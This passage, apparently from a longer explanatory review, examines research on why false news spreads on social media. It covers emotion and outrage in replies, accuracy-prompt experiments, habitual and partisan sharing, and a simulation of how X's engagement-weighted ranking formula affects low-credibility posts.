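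Information that supported participants' beliefs had about 1.5 times the odds of being shared in the first experiment and 1.44 times in the second, even though participants found it less surprising. Novelty had no detectable effect on sharing. This is weak evidence against the novelty explanation, because participants apparently did not notice which information was new.

Vosoughi and colleagues took surprised replies as support for their novelty explanation, but in these experiments people who rated information as more novel tended to rate it as slightly less surprising. A claim can be new but unsurprising if it is what the reader expected, and it can surprise someone who has heard it before but still finds it hard to believe. The experiments did not compare true news with false, but they suggest that surprise alone doesn't make people want to share something.

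### Emotions in the replies

To find out how people reacted to the stories, Vosoughi and colleagues compared the replies with a list of about 140,000 English words that the National Research Council of Canada had linked to eight basic emotions. They also used a list of emotional hashtags. If half the matches in the replies to a post were surprise words, for example, the post scored 50 per cent for surprise.

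| Emotion | Stronger in replies to | Largest gap between the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | False stories | 0.205 |
| Disgust | False stories | 0.102 |
| Joy | True stories | 0.061 |
| Trust | True stories | 0.060 |
| Anticipation | True stories | 0.038 |
| Sadness | True stories | 0.037 |

Most of these differences are small. For example, the sadness curves for true and false stories are never more than 3.7 percentage points apart. The p-values are close to zero mainly because there were so many replies. The paper's abstract says that false stories inspired fear, but the text reports no test for fear.

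Even the larger gap for surprise is hard to interpret, because the people who reply to a story may not be the ones who repost it. Someone who replies "I'm shocked you fell for this" is expressing surprise but is unlikely to repost the story. Replies to false stories also contained 13 per cent more words of disagreement than replies to true ones, so some of the surprise may have been disbelief.

Emotion can explain why false news spreads further than true news only if stories that provoke more emotion also spread further. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) tested this on the same Twitter data in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*. They scored replies with the same word list and arranged the eight emotions on four scales of opposites, such as anticipation against surprise and trust against disgust. They related the scores to cascade size,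 duration and structural virality, controlling for the original poster's account and for differences between stories.

False stories had larger cascades than comparable true ones when the replies expressed more anticipation, anger and trust. Surprise, fear and disgust had the opposite association, though a weaker one. A one-standard-deviation increase in how positive the replies were was also associated with a 61 per cent increase in cascade size for false stories relative to true ones.

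These results fit poorly with the original explanation, because surprise and disgust, the emotions that most distinguished replies to false stories, were not the ones associated with larger false cascades. Still, Pröllochs and colleagues report only associations, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Spreading widely may itself change the replies a post receives, since it then reaches strangers, who may reply differently from the poster's friends.

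The word list is also a crude measure of emotion. Pröllochs and colleagues give examples in which "police" counts as a word of trust, "food" as joy and "earthquake" as surprise, so the scores may partly reflect a story's subject. When the researchers asked people to rate the stories, the correlation between those ratings and the word-list scores was only 0.11 for positive or negative tone and 0.13 for emotions.

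Asking readers how they feel avoids this problem. Participants in *Emotions in misinformation studies* (2024) rated their own reactions, and false news made them angrier than real news did, by 0.67 points on a six-point scale. They also reported less joy after false news, but no clear difference in fear or sadness. On Twitter, however, Pröllochs and colleagues found more anger words in replies to true stories. Self-reports are probably the better guide to what people felt, but the results depend on which headlines the researchers choose.

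### Outrage

McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, studied moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at something a person considers morally wrong. They analysed about 1.06 million links on Facebook and 44,529 posts on Twitter, from 2017 and 2020–2021. They mostly compared low-credibility sources with trustworthy ones rather than checking individual stories.

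On Facebook, links to low-credibility sources drew more "Anger" reactions. On Twitter, the researchers looked for outrage in the replies. In the three datasets that divided sources into two groups, the odds of outrage were 1.57 to 2.66 times as high for low-credibility sources. The lowest figure came from users who had posted links to both kinds of source, so differences between audiences can't easily explain the whole gap.

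Posts that provoked outrage were also shared more, whichever kind of source they linked to. Outrage was more strongly associated with sharing for low-credibility sources in two of the Twitter datasets and for trustworthy sources in the third. Wide sharing may itself cause some of the outrage, because a widely shared post has more readers who might respond angrily. On Facebook, however, the association remained when the researchers controlled for audience size.

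An experiment gave firmer evidence that outrage encourages sharing. The researchers showed 730 Americans 20 headlines that Snopes had rated true or false. They chose some of each kind to provoke much more outrage than the others. Participants were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, and the effect was about the same for true and false ones. Overall, they were no more willing to share false headlines than true ones.

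Outrage therefore seems to help false news spread mainly because false news provokes more of it than true news does. When the experiment included true headlines chosen to be just as provocative, participants did not say they were more likely to share the false ones. The experiment did not measure actual sharing.

McLoughlin and colleagues also tested whether outrage makes people worse at recognising false stories. They found no clear effect when another 745 participants judged the accuracy of the same kind of headlines, though the estimate was imprecise. On Facebook, links with more Anger reactions were shared more often by people who had not opened them, but the same was true of links with other emotional reactions, so the pattern is not specific to outrage.

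### When reassurance spreads instead

Alarming stories do not always outcompete reassuring ones. In *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*, Krishna, Shirado and colleagues (2026) built a computer model of how false reassurance competes with a true warning and compared it with experiments from 2020 and 2022. The true and false messages in these experiments concerned the same event, so the competition was more like that between a falsehood and its correction, although the warning was not a response to the reassurance.

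In the earlier experiments, 1,240 people played in 54 online networks of 10 to 60 players. Each player started with $2 and had 75 seconds to decide whether to pay $1 to escape a disaster that might come. Those who stayed lost everything if it struck. One player in each network knew whether it was coming. Everyone could send "Safe" or "Danger" signals to four neighbours. Players who avoided disaster earned ten cents for each person in their group who made the right choice.

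Players strongly favoured reassurance at first. Disaster was coming in four of the eight 40-player networks, and 82 per cent of the opening signals in those four were "Safe". Across the experiments, false reassurance spread widely, while true warnings spread poorly.

The model includes a bias toward good news by counting each neighbour who signals "Safe" as 1.3 neighbours who signal "Danger". If two neighbours say "Safe" and two say "Danger", a player who adopts a belief has a 57 per cent chance of choosing "Safe". This bias is modest compared with the imbalance in the opening signals, where "Safe" outnumbered "Danger" by more than four to one. In simulations, Krishna and colleagues found that false reassurance tended to prevail when most of the early spreaders believed it.

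The reassurance was partly a reasonable guess. Players who thought a disaster was as likely as not could expect an average of $1 before the bonus, whether they stayed or left. When players could not communicate, 57 per cent of those without inside information stayed. Most people who signalled "Safe" at the start did not know whether it was true, and nobody had invented a striking story to deceive them.

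Experience could reverse the pattern. In another experiment, 626 people played four rounds, and some groups faced a disaster in the first and third. Most players in these groups did not conclude that they were safe in the second and fourth rounds, although they were. People seem to have accepted the message that fitted what they had come to expect, much as participants in Goebel and colleagues' experiments shared information that fitted their beliefs. A frightening falsehood may therefore spread more readily among people who already expect danger.

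### Interesting if true

People may also share a story they doubt because it would matter if it were true. A parent who hears that a children's medicine has been recalled might warn other parents before checking, since sharing a false alarm would do the parent little harm and a real recall could be important.

Three experiments with 904 participants tested this idea. Participants rated how accurate each news item was, how interesting it would be if true, and how willing they were to share it. They were more willing to share items they rated as more accurate or more interesting if true. They rated the false items as less accurate but more interesting if true, and overall they preferred to share the true ones.

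In a 2026 experiment, *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, participants also preferred the truth, saying they would share 11 per cent of true news items and 7 per cent of false ones. They had just judged each item's accuracy, which may have made them more careful than people who scroll through a feed out of habit. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people share false stories because they prefer falsehood.

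### What fabricators can choose

False stories might spread further, even if readers prefer the truth, because their inventors are not limited to what happened and can make up whatever is most likely to be shared. McLoughlin and colleagues point out that fabricators have a strong incentive to provoke outrage, because outrage draws attention and people who express it can seem more trustworthy. The same reasoning applies to novelty, disgust and how interesting a story would be if it were true.

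A simple model shows how false stories could be more striking than true ones. Suppose each possible story has a score from 0 to 100 for how striking it is, with all scores equally likely. A reporter picks the most striking of three real events, and a fabricator picks the most striking of 19 invented ones. The average score of the best of n stories is 100 × n ÷ (n + 1), which is 75 for the reporter and 95 for the fabricator.

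Suppose also that for every 1,000 people who see a true story, the number who share it equals the story's score. For a false story, the number is 10 less than the score, because some readers doubt it.

| | Average score | Shares lost to doubt | Shares per 1,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's true story | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Fabricator's false story | 95 | 10 | 85 |

The false story gets 13 per cent more shares, although readers would choose the true one if both were equally striking. When infectiousness (R) is close to 1, a difference of this size can multiply a story's reach.

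The supply explanation could also reconcile the experiments with the Twitter data. When researchers choose true and false headlines that are about equally striking, they remove the advantage fabricators get from inventing striking stories, and people share the true headlines at least as readily as the false ones. The stories on Twitter were not matched this way, so the advantage could remain. A platform that ranks posts by engagement could enlarge it.

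Some falsehoods, however, begin as jokes or honest mistakes, like the photo of a rapper that people on Facebook took for Trayvon Martin. People may still pass on the more striking ones and ignore the dull ones. Reporters also choose striking events and can exaggerate them in headlines, and the true stories in the 2018 study were striking enough to attract fact-checkers. This should reduce the difference in how striking the true and false stories were, but not necessarily remove it.

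### Telling supply from a taste for falsehood

Readers usually can't see directly whether a story is false, so they respond to how plausible it seems, who posted it and how it makes them feel. If they share false stories because those stories are more outrageous, an equally outrageous true story should be shared just as much.

Researchers could test the supply explanation by matching true and false stories on subject and on how new, outrageous and interesting readers find them. If the explanation is right, false stories should lose most of their lead. The headline experiment by McLoughlin and colleagues did something similar for outrage and found no lead for false headlines, but it used a small set of headlines and did not measure actual sharing.

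Researchers could also show all participants the same story and tell only some of them that it is false. If people prefer falsehood as such, those who are told should be more willing to share the story than those who aren't. If the story attracts people for other reasons, being told should make no difference or make them less willing to share it.

Dull falsehoods would be another useful test. Few people would expect an incorrect bus timetable, for example, to spread faster than a correct one. The fact-checked samples contain very few such claims, so researchers would have to collect false claims before knowing which ones would spread.

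Researchers could also use the existing Twitter data, since its 2,448 stories are few enough for people who don't know the verdicts to rate each one for novelty, outrage and interest if true. Adding those ratings to the regression by Vosoughi and colleagues would show how much of the 70 per cent increase in the odds of a repost they account for. Any remaining effect could come from some other feature of the stories, so it would not prove that people prefer falsehood. But if the effect of falsehood disappeared, the supply explanation would have much stronger support.

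## Experiments on whether sharers think about accuracy

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (*Nature*, 2021), Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and their colleagues argue that people often share false stories they could recognise as false, because they are not thinking about truth when they share. Someone scrolling through family photos, jokes and headlines may notice that a story is funny or flatters their party without asking whether it is true. The team's experiments compare false stories with true ones, not with corrections.

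### Judging a headline and sharing it

MIT News' *A remedy for the spread of false news?* describes the first experiment, in which 1,015 Americans saw 36 news items. Half the items were true, and half favoured each party. Pennycook and Rand's *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022) explains that experiments of this kind randomly assign people either to judge whether each item is accurate or to say whether they would share it. Participants would consider sharing 37.4 per cent of the false headlines that suited their politics, but judged only 18.2 per cent of such headlines accurate.

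Mistaken belief can't explain this gap. Even if everyone who thought a false headline was accurate also wanted to share it, they would account for fewer than half of the shares. Most participants also said it was very important to share only accurate news.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (2024) compared asking people whether they "would share" a claim with the weaker question of whether they would "consider sharing" it. The wording affected how well their answers distinguished true claims from false ones, while similar changes to the accuracy question had no such effect.

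Pennycook and Rand express their theory as a formula for how much a person wants to share an item:

U = −a₁β₁F + a₂β₂C₂ + … + aₖβₖCₖ

F is 1 if the item is false and 0 if it is true, and each C is some other quality, such as humour or political usefulness. Each β measures how much the person cares about that quality. Each a is 1 if the person is thinking about the quality and 0 if not. People can think about only a few qualities at once.

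Suppose Ana gives a weight of 3 to avoiding falsehoods, 2 to helping her party and 1 to humour. She can think about only two of these at a time, and she shares anything with a score above zero. She sees a false story that is funny and helps her party. If she thinks about politics and humour, the story scores 2 + 1 = 3 and she shares it. If she thinks about accuracy and politics, it scores −3 + 2 = −1 and she doesn't, although her values are the same. A reminder about accuracy would therefore stop her from sharing this story, but not a true one that helps her party. It would not stop her if she believed the false story.

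### Asking about accuracy first

In another test, the researchers asked half of the 1,507 participants to rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline before they decided what to share. This group said they would share 34 per cent of true headlines and 22 per cent of false ones, compared with about 33 and 28 per cent in the group that was not asked. Pennycook and Rand report that asking people how funny or entertaining headlines were had no such effect.

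In a final experiment, 710 participants judged the accuracy of each headline before deciding whether to share it. This cut the sharing of false headlines from about 30 to 15 per cent. The researchers attributed this drop, about half of the original false shares, to inattention. Another 33 per cent of the original false shares came from confusion, because people shared headlines they had wrongly judged to be true. In the remaining 16 per cent, people shared headlines they had judged to be false.

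This division depends on the procedure, because someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to share it, even if they would have thought about its accuracy anyway. In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023), when people judged a whole set of headlines before sharing any, sharing of false headlines fell from 13 to 9 per cent, a drop of less than a third. Confusion also affects sharing. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026), Chinese readers were more willing to share particular debunked claims when they had misjudged them.

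The Twitter field experiment avoided the embarrassment problem because participants did not know they were in a study. The team set up automated accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot" and followed people who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that publish misleading material. It then sent those who followed back a private message asking whether a non-political headline was accurate. The team messaged 5,379 users on randomly assigned dates, so on any day it could compare users who had received the message with those who had not.

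Over the next 24 hours, the users shared news from sites that fact-checkers rated as more trustworthy. Few users replied to the message, and the researchers couldn't see who had read it. They also measured the quality of the sites rather than the truth of each story.

Publicly correcting people can lower the quality of the news they share. Pennycook and Rand cite another Twitter experiment, in which automated accounts posing as ordinary users corrected people who had posted false news. Those people then reposted lower-quality news, perhaps because the correction made them think about the argument instead of accuracy.

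### How large the effect is now

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), an early study, suggested that a single question about accuracy could nearly triple sharing discernment, the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the experiment with 701 people and found no clear effect. After they added 882 more people, the gap in the combined data was 0.14 standard deviations with the question and 0.10 without it. The p-value of 0.017 is not corrected for testing the data twice, so this is fairly weak confirmation.

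Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, pooled all 20 of their group's American experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven were unpublished, so the analysis did not favour the successful experiments that journals tend to publish. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy prompts lowered average willingness to share false headlines by about 10 per cent, from 0.341 to 0.309. Willingness to share true headlines barely changed, rising from 0.396 to 0.404.

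The same result appears in the paper as a 72 per cent increase in discernment. Both figures are correct, because the original gap between true and false headlines was only about 0.05 and adding 0.04 to it is a large proportional increase.

The largest tests used ads that reminded people to think about accuracy. Lin, Garro and colleagues ran one trial with 33 million Facebook users and another on Twitter. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026) reports that the ads reduced misinformation sharing among people who had shared it before.

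| Test | Participants | Reduction in false sharing |
|---|---|---|
| One accuracy question, survey | 1,507 | About 21% |
| Various prompts, 20 surveys | 26,863 | About 10% |
| Advertisements on Facebook | 33 million | 2.6% |
| Advertisements on Twitter | 75,763 in the working paper; over 157,000 in the 2026 article | Up to 6.3% |

Judging by these results, the effect is probably real but small. A better-placed reminder might do more than the advertisements did, since people can easily ignore an advertisement. Even a small reduction in infectiousness (R) could matter if it applied to everyone who shared a story, because reach is very sensitive to R when R is near 1.

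Nobody has shown that the effect lasts. In the surveys it persisted while people went through 20 to 30 headlines, which takes only a few minutes. The Facebook trial followed people for one hour after the advertisement. Pennycook and Rand see little reason to expect a single reminder to last long, and suggest platforms rotate reminders so people don't learn to ignore them.

Prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the surveys' attention checks. The prompts worked better for older and more reflective people. They worked less well for Republicans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, but the more representative samples showed no clear difference between the parties. Pennycook and Rand don't know whether prompts affect the few accounts that share most false news, because the people who run them may never take part in surveys.

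Epstein, Berinsky and colleagues (2021) identified several other effective prompts in *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*. Treatments that combined an accuracy question with other prompts were roughly twice as effective as the question alone. More specific warnings can make people less willing to share false items but also slightly less willing to share true ones, as happened when high school students in *Good news or bad news?* (2025) learned that positive content was more likely to be false.

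Most of this research is American, but *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* tested accuracy prompts more widely. Pennycook and Rand describe the early international evidence as broadly favourable.

*Combating misinformation*, a comparison of nine interventions with 33,233 Americans, found that many kinds improved discernment in both judging and sharing. Some taught people about misinformation, and others directed their attention. Because interventions aimed at other causes also help, the success of accuracy prompts doesn't show that inattention is the main cause of sharing false news.

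### Sharing out of habit

Ceylan and colleagues argue that likes and comments reward many people for sharing until they do it automatically, prompted by the sight of a post with a share button, whatever the post contains. The researchers ran four studies in which 2,476 people chose which of 16 headlines they would share on Facebook. They measured habit by asking how strongly people agreed with statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do without thinking."

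The 15 per cent of participants with the strongest sharing habits made 30 to 40 per cent of the false shares. People who share the most of everything will also share many falsehoods, so this figure alone doesn't show that habit makes people careless about truth. Ceylan and colleagues therefore compared how often people shared true and false headlines. In their second study, they estimated that people with strong habits shared 42 per cent of true headlines and 26 per cent of false ones, while people with weak habits shared 13 per cent of true headlines and 3 per cent of false ones.

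Transparent Replications, a project that re-examines psychology papers, found serious problems with that study in its *Report #12* (2025). The percentages came from a statistical model, and the model's "weak habit" group had a score below the lowest possible. The study also ran no quality checks on its sample. People who clicked at random would have scored near the middle of the habit scale, well above the average of 2.26 out of 7, and would have shared true and false headlines equally. A few such people could have produced some of the apparent habit effect.

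Transparent Replications also objected to how the researchers measured discernment. The table shows one of its hypothetical examples, with two more measures calculated from the same numbers.

| | Frequent sharer | Occasional sharer |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines shared, out of 8 | 5 | 2 |
| False headlines shared, out of 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Right decisions, out of 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Odds of sharing a true headline ÷ odds for a false one | 1.67 | 2.33 |
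| False headlines as a share of all headlines shared | 44% | 33% |

Both people make nine right decisions, but the occasional sharer looks 1.4 times as discerning when measured by odds. When Transparent Replications counted right decisions in the real data, people with the strongest possible habit did only 3.6 percentage points worse than those with the weakest, or about half a headline in 16. But this measure isn't obviously better, because it doesn't reflect the higher proportion of false news that the frequent sharer's friends would see.

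Ceylan and colleagues also claimed that prompts do not help habitual sharers, but by their own estimates, judging accuracy first cut the sharing of false news among strongly habitual people from 30 to 22 per cent. Their test found only that the effect of prompts did not detectably differ between people with strong and weak habits. They reject most of the criticism and say they have replicated the habit effect many times, including in samples with quality checks.

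Their fourth study, which had fewer problems, tested whether rewards could change how people share. Some of the 601 participants earned points over 80 trials for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones. When the rewards stopped, these people shared 66 per cent of new true headlines and 24 per cent of new false ones, compared with 40 and 24 per cent among people who had never received rewards. The training increased sharing of true headlines but did not reduce sharing of false ones. This fits the habit account, but 80 key presses in one session are a poor substitute for years of using Facebook, and participants may have kept doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

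### Sharing to hurt the other side

Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021) emphasise a more deliberate motive, hostility towards political opponents, in *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing on Twitter*. They surveyed more than 2,300 American Twitter users and linked their answers to what they had shared. People who said they hated their political opponents were the most likely to share fake news, and they favoured stories that made those opponents look bad. Hostility also helped explain who shared partisan news from credible outlets.

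The study used real posts rather than what people said they would share. But it was correlational, so hostility may not have caused the sharing. People who hate their opponents may also see more fake news, and those false stories may increase their hatred.

The three accounts overlap, since a person can share a partisan story out of habit without considering whether it is true. But they make different predictions about who shares falsehoods and what would stop them.

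| Account | Who should share the most falsehoods | What should happen when they think about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | People who rarely stop to consider truth | They share fewer of the falsehoods they can recognise |
| Habit | People who share most automatically, even news that hurts their own side | Little changes until the platform's rewards or buttons change |
| Partisan motive | People most hostile to the other party | They still share falsehoods that damage their opponents |

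The prompt experiments support the first prediction. Across 15 of them, prompts reduced sharing most for headlines that other people had rated least plausible. The correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the change in sharing was about 0.77. Prompts were also more effective on headlines that suited participants' politics. If people mostly shared such headlines knowing they were false, prompts should have been less effective on them. But participants were already more willing to share these headlines, which left more sharing to reduce.

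The most distinctive evidence for habit is that people with strong sharing habits showed less political bias. Ceylan and colleagues estimated that people with strong habits shared 45 per cent of headlines that agreed with their politics and 16 per cent of those that didn't, compared with 21 and 3 per cent for people with weak habits. These estimates came from the same kind of model as the disputed estimates, and all the headlines in this study were true.

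Some people share news they know is false. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, lists social rewards, interest and entertainment among the reasons. None of the three accounts has to explain every sharer's behavior. An accuracy prompt may help someone who is distracted but have no effect on a committed activist.

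### Clickbait and accurate posts

In November 2026 Vijaykumar published *The clickbait paradox* in *PLOS ONE*. In this experiment, 203 adults saw mock social media posts that were true or false, with or without a clickbait style. They rated how likely they were to like, comment on or share each post, and how truthful and credible it seemed.

Participants rated false posts as less truthful and engaged with them less overall, but they were not clearly less willing to share them. This resembles the gap that Pennycook and colleagues found between judging and sharing, but it doesn't fully fit their explanation, because asking about truthfulness should have made people think about accuracy. Participants were unlikely to engage with any of the posts, so a difference in sharing would have been hard to detect, and a sample of 203 people is too small to rule out a modest difference.

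Clickbait lowered engagement, mainly among people who knew more about how news media work. It also made posts, especially accurate ones, seem less truthful and credible. A news outlet that gives a true story a sensational headline to compete with fabricators may make readers doubt the story. The experiment did not measure clicks, so people may still click on headlines that they say put them off.

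### What people say they would share

Most of these experiments asked people what they would share, and their answers had no consequences for them. *Who shares fake news on social media?* (2024) compared stated willingness to share with actual sharing in sub-Saharan Africa, using a false article about vaccines and infertility. About 52 per cent of participants said they would share it on Facebook. When they could do so immediately afterwards, only about 14 per cent did.

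The surveys can still be used to compare true and false headlines if people exaggerate their willingness to share both by the same proportion. But people may exaggerate more for headlines that make them look well informed, or be less willing to admit to sharing ones that look dubious.

A survey also differs from a feed in ways that affect attention. Participants must decide about every headline, while people on a platform scroll past most posts without considering whether to share them. Half the headlines in a typical survey are false, which may make participants more suspicious. Real posts come from friends and show how many people have liked them, and both can distract from accuracy. Surveys might therefore understate how often people fail to think about accuracy, even if they exaggerate how much people share.

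### When carelessness favours false stories

If people ignored truth completely, they would share true and false stories equally when the stories were otherwise alike, so inattention alone can't explain why false stories would spread further than true ones. Habit alone can't explain it either, because people who share almost everything also share true stories. In the 20 pooled experiments, participants were slightly more willing to share the true headlines even without a prompt to think about accuracy.

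Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false stories also spread further than true ones on subjects other than politics, so hostility between parties can't explain the whole difference on Twitter. Partisan motives could still favour falsehood directly if invented stories are more useful than real ones for attacking opponents.

Carelessness matters more if false stories are more striking than true ones, for example because they are more novel or outrageous. In the example of the reporter and the fabricator, the false story drew 85 shares per 1,000 readers and the true one 75. If readers stopped thinking about truth, the false story would draw 95, and its lead would grow from 13 to 27 per cent. A reminder that cut false sharing by 10 per cent, as in the surveys, would reduce the 85 shares to about 77 and remove most of the lead. The 2.6 per cent reduction found on Facebook would leave about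 83 shares.

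## What X's ranking formula adds

People choose what to share from the posts a platform shows them, and X ranks posts by the response each is predicted to get. If false stories attract quick responses, ranking could show them to more people and add to the lead they already get from users' sharing choices. To examine this possibility, Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt X's published recommendation system and ran it in a simulation. They compared posts linking to low-credibility sources with posts linking to mainstream news, so their main results don't cover individual false stories or corrections.

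Ranking can't be the whole explanation of the 2018 result. Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016 (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*), and Vosoughi and colleagues' data cover 2006 to 2017. For most of that period, users saw the newest posts from accounts they followed. Ranking may still have helped false stories that spread in 2016, which was also an American election year. Comparing cascades from before and after the change would help show how much.

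### From 1,500 posts to one score

X published much of its recommendation code in March 2023. When a user opened the "For You" feed, the system collected about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and a simple statistical model narrowed the pool. For each remaining post, a neural network estimated the chance that the user would reply, repost, like it or react in some other way. The system then multiplied each chance by a fixed weight and added up the results:

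S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the estimated chance of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight X gave that reaction. Posts with higher scores appeared higher in the feed. The 2023 weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes.

Suppose post A has a 1 per cent chance of a reply, a 10 per cent chance of a repost and a 30 per cent chance of a like. For post B, the chances are 2, 3 and 10 per cent.

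| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply (chance × 13.5) | 0.135 | 0.270 |
| Repost (chance × 1.0) | 0.100 | 0.030 |
| Like (chance × 0.5) | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Score | 0.385 | 0.350 |

Post A ranks higher, although B is twice as likely to get a reply, because A's likes and reposts make up for its missing replies. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". Changing the weights changes how many likes it takes to replace a reply, but likes can still make up the difference. With a reply weight of 20, for example, B would lead by 0.48 to 0.45. If A's chance of a like then rose to 50 per cent, A would score 0.55 and lead again.

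Li and Gao argue that this matters because a like or repost takes one click, while a reply takes some thought. They group quote posts (reposts with an added comment) with replies.

### Fewer replies at equal engagement

Li and Gao tested whether low-credibility posts draw quicker reactions, using 40.3 million posts about the 2024 American election. Only 2.2 per cent of these linked to a site on their lists of low-credibility and mainstream sources. They compared low-credibility and mainstream posts that had the same total engagement.

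| Average per post | Low-credibility | Mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Reposts | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Likes | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Replies as a share of replies, reposts and quotes | 33.0% | 46.4% |

The reply percentages in the last row leave out likes, which were the most common reaction. With likes included, the averages imply that replies made up about 12 per cent of reactions to low-credibility posts and 15 per cent of reactions to mainstream ones, a smaller difference than the last row suggests.

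Among 18,884 original posts linking to listed sites, low-credibility posts received 20.6 per cent of the views, and the average low-credibility post got about a third as many views as the average mainstream one. Despite its title, Li and Gao's paper does not show that misinformation reaches more people than mainstream news does. Li and Gao instead claim that low-credibility posts get more exposure than they would if the system required thoughtful responses.

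### A threshold for replies

Their proposed remedy is to lower the score of any post that is unlikely to draw replies or quotes. The system would multiply each score by

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(T − θ) ÷ c))

Here T is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ (theta) is the threshold, and c sets how sharply the penalty begins. A post at the threshold keeps half its score, one far above it keeps nearly all, and one far below it loses most.

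In the example, θ is 0.2 and c is 0.05. Post A has a T of 0.135, so it keeps 21 per cent of its score. Post B has a T of 0.270 and keeps 80 per cent.

| Rule | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 weights | 0.385 | 0.350 |
| Reply weight cut to 5.0, other weights unchanged | 0.300 | 0.180 |
| 2023 weights with the threshold | 0.082 | 0.281 |

Post B now leads comfortably. Even if A were certain to get a like, it would score only 0.157.

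Li and Gao tested the threshold on 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 mainstream posts. They trained a smaller version of X's neural network to predict the reactions, and set each post's exposures (the number of times the feed shows it) in proportion to its score. The average low-credibility post fell a further 37.8 exposures behind the average mainstream one. For comparison, a post with the median score received about 101 exposures under the original formula.

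This figure exaggerates the benefit, because the simulator always gives a post with the median score the same exposure. If three posts score 2, 4 and 8, they receive about 50, 101 and 202 exposures. If a threshold halves the first two scores, the third post receives 404, even though its score hasn't changed. Total exposure and the differences between posts both increase.

Li and Gao recognise this problem at stricter settings and also report results with total exposure held constant. At their standard setting, the share of exposure going to low-credibility posts fell by 5.0 per cent and the mainstream share rose by 3.9 per cent, which implies that the low-credibility share fell from about 44 per cent to about 42 per cent. At the strictest setting they report, it fell by 8.2 per cent. By this measure, the way X adds up reactions has only a modest effect on low-credibility posts' share of exposure.

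They found that the change did not reduce engagement. Expected reactions per exposure rose by about 17 per cent at the standard setting, because exposure moved to posts with higher predicted engagement. The 10 per cent of posts with the highest scores stayed the same. That would make the change easier for X to accept, but it suggests that people who read only the top of their feeds might notice little difference.

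### Why new weights did little

X could also try to favour thoughtful responses by changing its formula's weights. Li and Gao tested 2,083 combinations, and 74.3 per cent of them helped low-credibility posts relative to mainstream ones. Giving no weight to likes and reposts achieved only 6.9 per cent of the threshold's effect. The best combination achieved 74.6 per cent, but it ranked posts by predicted quotes alone. Among combinations that kept the order of posts close to X's own, the best achieved 24.3 per cent.

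The comparison may favour the threshold if it uses the measure that allows total exposure to grow. Still, the results show that giving replies a higher weight does not reliably reduce the exposure of low-credibility sources.

X has since moved in the opposite direction. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 and also set the value of a quote at 5.0. In the simulation, the new weights barely changed the order of posts and had no clear effect on the difference between low-credibility and mainstream sources. They increase post A's lead in the invented example, but real posts rarely show such a clear tradeoff between replies and likes.

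The threshold's effect had the same direction in all 46 variations that Li and Gao tried, including different neural networks, training data and definitions of a thoughtful response. It also held at all 23 settings of the alternative formulas. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one arbitrary choice, but they all used the same basic simulator. One check, changing the number of simulated users, was bound to give identical results because the simulator calculates each post's spread without them.

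### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation gives each post a fixed amount of exposure over 24 hours, on a schedule that depends only on when it was posted, and reposts bring no new readers. It therefore can't show whether ranking makes false stories spread faster or through longer chains. It could also understate the effect of ranking on reach, because more exposure at every step of a chain would raise infectiousness (R).

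The rebuilt system is also much simpler than X's. It predicts four kinds of reaction, while Twitter's April 2023 formula had ten, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). One of the missing reactions is negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that negative feedback had a high weight, so users may already have been able to push some dubious posts down.

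X released newer code in January 2026, but researchers told Engadget that it did not give them the kind of transparency they needed to understand the current system (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 design because X was using it when the 2024 posts were written, so their results may not hold for the current system.

The results may not apply to other periods either. Li and Gao's only check on timing used another week from the same election. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if X switched everyone to a chronological feed. In the model, people reposted less on average, but more in about a third of the months.

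### Sources, claims and hostile replies

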